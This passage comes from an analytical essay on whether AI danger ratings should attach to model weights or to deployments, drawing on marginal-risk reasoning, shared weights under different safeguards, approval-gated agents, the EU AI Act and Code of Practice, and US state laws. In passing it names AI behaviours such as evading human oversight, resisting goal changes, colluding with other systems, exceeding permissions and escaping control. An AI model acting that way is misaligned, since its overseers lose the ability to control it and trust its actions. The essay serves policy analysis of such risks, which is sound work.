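Suppose a government hacking unit could reach 8 with Model A and 7 without it, while a group of amateurs could reach 6 with it and 1 without it. The model adds 1 for the government unit and 5 for the amateurs. The best-resourced group determines the worst case, but the model may make a larger difference to people who have few alternatives. (The subtraction assumes that each step on the scale represents the same amount of danger, which is easy to stipulate for invented ratings and hard to justify for real ones.)

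Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues had applied this approach to open-weight models and found that these models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk in creating non-consensual intimate images. The finding about software flaws covered models available by early 2024, and the exploit results for Mythos 5.1 suggest that a new comparison could give a very different result.

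Comparing each release with existing tools can also hide a large change. Suppose the danger from existing tools is 3, and five developers in turn publish models that raise it to 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Each developer can truthfully say that its model added only 1, but together they have added 5. A reviewer should therefore also compare the latest model with a fixed starting point. The smaller figure is still relevant to a decision about one release, because withholding the fifth model would leave the first four available.

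Claims about added danger also need evidence. Anthropic expects that less capable models than Fable could have produced comparable results in the Trajectory Labs sessions that ended in a working exploit. If so, Fable added little danger in those sessions. To test this expectation, someone would have to give the same testers the same tasks and only the weaker models.

### The same weights under different safeguards

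Anthropic and OpenAI each sell a single set of weights with different safeguards for different customers. Anthropic says its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have "identical model weights". Fable is available to everyone and blocks certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations. Restricting access to only one of them would make no sense if danger depended on the weights alone.

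Anthropic rated Mythos in most of its risk assessments to measure what the model could do without safeguards. It based its judgement about biological weapons on tests of Mythos and the helpful-only version. It turned the safeguards off for its cyber tests and placed Mythos in the lower of two tiers, which covers models that can assist a cyberattack but still need people to carry out a large one. These ratings are closer to ratings of released weights than of the product the public can buy.

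Anthropic did not report separate tests of Fable's ability to carry out cyberattacks. When Fable's classifiers flag a request, most versions of the product pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers consistently flagged the tasks in all the cyber capability tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The public product's cyberattack rating is therefore based on Opus 4.8's performance. Anthropic's conclusion holds for requests the classifiers recognise, but the Trajectory Labs testers got useful pieces of code from Fable itself with requests that its rules allow.

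The threshold in one of Anthropic's two autonomy assessments depends partly on deployment. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. Only the last condition is about what the model can do. Anthropic says that all three apply to Mythos 5.1, but the first two could stop applying if Anthropic used the model less or gave it less access. The other assessment covers whether the model could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI research. The most important evidence for that assessment is the model's performance in Anthropic's own daily work, a deployment with skilled colleagues and many internal tools.

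Anthropic has relied on shared weights to judge a model's tendencies, rather than its abilities. It tested how often an earlier model, Mythos 5, behaved badly and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model was the same. This is reasonable for habits that come from training, although OpenAI's findings after the Hugging Face incident suggest that the harness can greatly affect how often a bad habit appears.

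OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra one cyber rating as a model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra meets the company's Critical threshold, which means that "with the right tools and access" it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The condition about tools and access makes this a worst-case rating of what Astra could do in a suitable configuration, even if OpenAI offers that configuration to very few people.

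The versions that customers can use are quite different. OpenAI planned to open advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version helps with defensive tasks such as security code review but does not write exploits. The article also reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a score that cannot describe the public version if that version does block exploit writing. Both the score and the label "Critical" are very useful to someone responsible for protecting the weights, but of little use to a company judging its own risk from having Astra review its code.

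A developer needs a rating for the model because it has to make some decisions before deployment. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published nearly four weeks before the release, said that internal tests had left the company unable to rule out Critical capabilities. OpenAI had to decide how to protect the weights and what to offer before there was a public deployment to rate. "Cannot rule out" is also a sensible way to report such tests, because a success in one configuration can show that a model is above a threshold, but failures in the configurations tried so far do not show that it is below.

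Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed its additional safety work on Astra to prevent unauthorised actions by the model itself as well as misuse. Vetting customers helps with misuse, but an honest customer's agent can still exceed its permissions. A trusted tester who gets Astra with fewer restrictions may be unlikely to misuse it but still be running one of the more dangerous configurations.

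### One approval short of a threshold

Ratings often depend on whether a system passes a test without human help. Feng and colleagues show how this can mislead, using the example of an agent that tries to generate revenue, which some company policies have treated as a sign of dangerous autonomy. A Level 5 agent makes money by itself and passes the test, while a Level 4 agent fails because it stops to ask for an approval that never comes. If a user could have let the Level 4 agent continue with a simple approval, the two agents pose similar risks despite their different results.

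How similar the risks are depends on the user. Suppose the user approves the necessary step with probability $a$, and the Level 4 agent succeeds in 90% of attempts once it has approval. The agent then succeeds with probability $0.9a$. In a test without a user, $a$ is zero and the agent looks harmless. If the user wants it to make money by fraud, $a$ is 1, and it succeeds as often as an otherwise identical Level 5 agent. A user who means no harm but approves as readily as Anthropic's testers did, 86% of the time, would still let it succeed in about 77% of attempts. Requiring approval provides real protection only if the user is paying attention and unwilling to allow the harm.

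The 2 that Model A received as an agent that needs approval therefore depends on having a user of that kind. An evaluator could find out how much the result depends on the user by repeating a failed test with a program that approves every request. If the agent then passes, only the approval was missing. If it still fails and needs a week of an expert's advice, the failure is much better evidence that the system is safe when used by people without such an expert. When a developer is considering publishing the weights, the evaluator should remove the approval step, since anyone who downloads them can do that.

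## What laws and company policies attach to

An evaluator can choose which deployments a danger rating covers. A lawmaker also has to decide who must act on that rating: the company that developed the model, the one that built a system around the model, or the one that runs the system. The European Union gives duties to all three, and its law uses the word "autonomy" for both models and systems.

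### Autonomy in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. *Article 3*, reproduced on the European Commission's website, defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The definition sets no minimum level of autonomy, so all four deployments of the online shop's model, including the chat window, would probably count. It also ties autonomy to design, much as Feng and colleagues do.

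The Act's definition of a general-purpose model does not mention autonomy. It covers models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission quotes an explanatory recital from the Act's preamble, which states that models are not systems on their own and need further components, such as a user interface, to form a system. So far the Act fits the deployment view, because autonomy appears only once a model is part of a system.

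But autonomy does matter in the Act's rules for the most advanced models, which it calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their providers have extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission can designate a model as one of these, and its *Recital 111* page lists some of the criteria, including the model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to". The full list is in Annex XIII of the Act. Citing point (e) of that annex, the Commission says a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation. Recital 110, in a copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also lists "the level of autonomy of the model" among the influences on systemic risk.

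The same law therefore assigns autonomy to both systems and models. This is consistent if a system's autonomy is what its designers grant and a model's autonomy is its capacity. Access to tools is harder to explain this way. A company may sell a model with a web browser and a command line, while someone who downloads the same weights gets only the tools she adds herself. A regulator therefore has to specify a product before determining which tools "the model" has.

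The Act also has a simpler test that avoids this problem. It presumes that a model belongs to the most advanced class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells providers to estimate this figure before the main training run starts, and to report it within two weeks if they expect to pass the threshold. A model can therefore come under the rules before it is trained or deployed.

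A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than expected from the figure. The Commission advises providers to include details such as the model's expected tool use, so even this argument is partly about deployment. But the Commission does not accept that safeguards make a capable model safe enough to leave the class. In its view such a model "still poses systemic risks", and the safeguards count only towards the duty to reduce them, so the classification is close to a worst-case rating of the weights.

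### Three headings in the Code of Practice

Providers can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety and security chapter sorts possible sources of systemic risk under three main headings, and autonomy comes under two of them.

| Heading | Entries that bear on autonomy | What they correspond to |
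|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | "capabilities to operate autonomously"; long-horizon planning; evading human oversight; using tools | Capacity for autonomy |
| Propensities | "lawlessness"; harmful resistance to having its goals changed; colluding with other AI systems | The model's tendency to keep to its limits |
| Affordances and other sources | access to tools; "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)" | Permissions, oversight and granted autonomy |

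The Code is clearer than the Act because it separates what a model can do alone from what people let it do alone. Its wording is still confusing, since it gives "degree of model autonomy" as an example of human oversight, which an operator can change without modifying the model. The third heading explicitly covers configurations and the context in which a provider offers the model, as well as the model's properties.

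The Code does not treat these headings equally when a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. For the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, it requires the provider to set tiers of risk "defined in terms of model capabilities". The provider may add propensities, estimates of risk and other measures, but does not have to. A provider could therefore meet this requirement without limiting how much oversight its customers remove.

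The tests behind those tiers must still take deployment into account. The chapter applies to models, not systems, but it asks providers to consider the software that others may foreseeably integrate a model into. Testers must elicit at least as much capability from the model as the relevant attackers could. They must also test the model as it is expected to be used, for instance with an equivalent harness and tools. Otherwise a provider could test its model in a basic harness and rate a much weaker agent than the one it sells.

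The Code's glossary also uses "model" to cover more than the weights. One model can have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools" and versions with different safeguards, so identical weights with and without a browser could be two versions of one model. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, even after further training has changed the weights. Because "model" in EU law means something like a family of weights and configurations with a common origin and a responsible company, a duty that applies to a model does not show that lawmakers hold the model view.

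### Whether a new harness makes a new model

Under the EU rules, the effect of a new harness depends on who adds it. A provider that follows the Code sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why its model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, such as further training, "access to additional tools", more computing power during use, or a material change in how the model fits into AI systems. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update and a new risk assessment before offering the change on the market. A product like OpenAI's always-on dots, which uses a model already on sale, could require a new assessment even though the weights are the same.

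The test for other companies is about training. In its guidelines, the Commission treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this it uses computing power. If the original training took $C_0$ operations and the modification took $C_1$, the company becomes a provider when

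$$C_1 > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_0.$$

Writing a harness takes no training, so $C_1$ is zero. This seems to mean that a company can put another company's model into an unsupervised agent without becoming responsible for the model. The guidelines do not mention harnesses, though, and they are not legally binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

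The rule is easy to apply but does not match the concern behind it well. A different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on a benchmark by 36 points without any training. A small amount of training can also matter, for example by weakening a model's refusals. Such changes would normally use far less than a third of the original training compute, and the Commission expects few modifications to reach that threshold at present.

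Whether a modification makes a company a provider can also depend on what the company knows about the original model. If it cannot find out or estimate how much computing power the original took, and the model is one with systemic risk, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of $10^{25}$ operations, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. Suppose the original took $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations and the modification took $5 \times 10^{24}$. A company that knows the original figure is below its threshold of $2 \times 10^{25}$, but a company that cannot find out or estimate that figure exceeds the substitute threshold and becomes a provider.

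### What the Act asks of a system

The company that builds the harness may still have duties as the provider of a system. The Act defines systems partly by their autonomy, but these duties depend mainly on what the system is for and much less on how autonomous it is. The Commission explains that a system is high-risk if it has one of the listed uses in sensitive areas such as employment, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, or if it belongs to certain regulated products. The shop's agent in deployment (d), with the live passwords and nobody watching, probably has none of these uses. An agent that ranks job applicants probably has one, even if a recruiter has to approve each of its steps.

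Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements that include human oversight, and must assess the system before it goes on the market. They may have to assess it again after a *substantial modification*, which Article 3 defines as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Switching off approval prompts in the recruitment agent could qualify because it affects human oversight, while replacing the model with a similar one might not. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the European regulation think tank CERRE, warns that a change of use can also move a system into a higher risk class, for example when someone repurposes a system designed for ordinary use for a high-risk area. This is easy to do with a general-purpose agent, because a user can change its purpose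 by typing a new request.

For now, the rules for models matter more. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The EU has postponed the duties for systems with one of the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Until those dates, the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules apply to systems, but its human oversight requirement does not.

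### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places its duties on developers. Certain developers of large models must publish how they manage risk, explain how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and report some safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

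California's SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that this total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications. A harness doesn't add to this total, so a company that only builds agents around other companies' models seems to fall outside this law too.

California's definition of an AI "model" is almost the same as the EU's definition of an AI "system". According to a California State Assembly analysis, the state's bill defines an artificial intelligence model as a kind of system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and can work out from its input what outputs to produce. Neither legislature was probably trying to settle whether autonomy belongs to a model's weights or to its deployment, so the different terms are weak evidence that the two laws disagree about this.

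California's SB 53, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model in one of several ways. One is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which a chatbot could do without any autonomy. Another is carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The Future of Privacy Forum's summary also lists escaping the control of the developer or user.

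So the law uses training to decide which models it covers, places the duties on the developer, and describes part of the harm in terms of exercised autonomy. The word "meaningful" could matter if an agent carries out a destructive cyberattack in a deployment like (b) and its user approved every command without reading any. The settings would show constant human intervention, but the user's effective oversight would be close to zero. A court or regulator might have to ask what the user saw and whether she was likely to refuse.

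New York's RAISE Act also makes developers responsible. When it was still a bill, the Future of Privacy Forum described its standard as narrower than California's because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Such a standard makes deployment matter indirectly. If a customer removes every safeguard from an agent and gives it access to a power station, the developer can argue that the customer's choices, not its own, made the harm probable. That argument would be weaker if the developer had published the weights knowing that many people would do the same.

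### Autonomy in the companies' own frameworks

The largest developers also have policies that tie safeguards to thresholds, and the early versions treated autonomy as a danger in its own right. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked "model autonomy" as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework, removing model autonomy from the tracked categories, adding AI self-improvement, and moving long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to a list of areas for further research.

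Google DeepMind made a similar change to its Frontier Safety Framework. The May 2024 version listed autonomy as one of four domains, with a threshold for models that can acquire resources and sustain copies of themselves. The February 2025 version dropped the separate domain but kept autonomy within the thresholds for automating AI research.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy placed any model that showed low-level autonomous capabilities at its third safety level, regardless of how those capabilities might be used. By October 2024, the policy had a more specific threshold for autonomous AI research. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in 2026. Its assessments of Mythos 5.1 that year again covered AI research, along with the threshold that depends partly on how people use the model and what they let it access.

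All three companies have therefore moved from autonomy in general towards particular things that an autonomous model could do. This partly answers the objection by McDermid and colleagues that a model's ability to run copies of itself is not a risk until somebody specifies what the copies are for. Most thresholds still describe what a model could do in a suitable harness, rather than how it is deployed. Autonomy has also become part of how the frameworks describe other dangers. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, for example, requires that the model can work without a person guiding each step.

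### Duties that follow the weights

Some duties make sense only for the weights. Under the Code, providers must protect a model against theft and unauthorised release until they publish its weights or securely delete them. They must keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy, encrypt the copies, and limit who can reach them. At a minimum, they must plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to a million euros. These duties are the same whether customers use the model for chat or for unsupervised work, because a thief could use stolen weights for either.

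A model is exempt from these security duties if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning resembles marginal risk, because guarding a weaker model adds little when anyone can already get a stronger one. Since the exemption compares only capabilities, the Code would not require a company to protect the weights of a less capable model even if that model were much more prone to overstep its limits.

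Publishing the weights ends the duty to guard them but not the provider's other duties. The AI Act exempts some open-weight models from part of its paperwork, but the Commission says this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The remedies are weaker after publication, however. The Code lists restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model among the possible responses to a risk the provider finds unacceptable. A provider can do this quickly with a hosted model, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

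Other duties depend on facts that exist only once people are using the model. Providers that follow the Code must monitor it after release, including inside their own products. They must also report serious incidents, within two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The report must cover the inputs and any failed safeguards, which can't be learned from the weights. A provider may know very little about products built by others, and the Code calls for a description of how its model fits into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

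### Which target works better

The practical reason to regulate models is that there are few of them. Only a small number of companies can afford a training run above $10^{25}$ operations. They know in advance when they will start one, and each can count the copies of its model until it publishes the weights. Deployments are far more numerous, and a user can change one by editing a settings file, so inspectors could not check most of these changes. Regulating only deployments would also leave nobody responsible for guarding a dangerous model before its release.

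The case for regulating deployments is that an inspector can check in a deployment whether anyone is able to stop the agent. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue for a fundamental shift of oversight towards the orchestration layer, where software coordinates agents and tools, because interacting agents create new risks of misalignment. The Hugging Face incident partly supports them, since the agents exchanged messages that nobody had meant to allow. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), by contrast, holds that the existing framework already addresses agents' risks in principle, even without a legal definition of an agent, but that applying it to them requires dedicated analysis.

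A regulator could oversee how AI is deployed without inspecting every deployment. It could concentrate on high-stakes uses, as the AI Act does, or on the few companies whose default settings determine the oversight in thousands of products. Autonomy certificates are another option. They would cover the combination of model and configuration, but renewing them would be expensive for agents that change every week.

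Anyone writing rules about deployments must also decide what oversight to require. The simplest rule would be that a person must approve every action. In its February 2026 study of agents in use, Anthropic advised lawmakers against this because it said the requirement would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It wanted rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that advice, because an agent that stops at every step is slower and harder to sell. Six months later, the company made automatic review the default in Claude Code.

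The advice may still be right. People who face hundreds of prompts a week seem to stop reading them, and a legal duty to click would not make them more attentive. But in Yan's experiment, which was too short for much of a habit to form, people who approved each action seemed to do no worse than automatic review. The law could therefore require a person's approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the shop's customer records. A person who sees one such prompt a week is less likely to approve it without reading.
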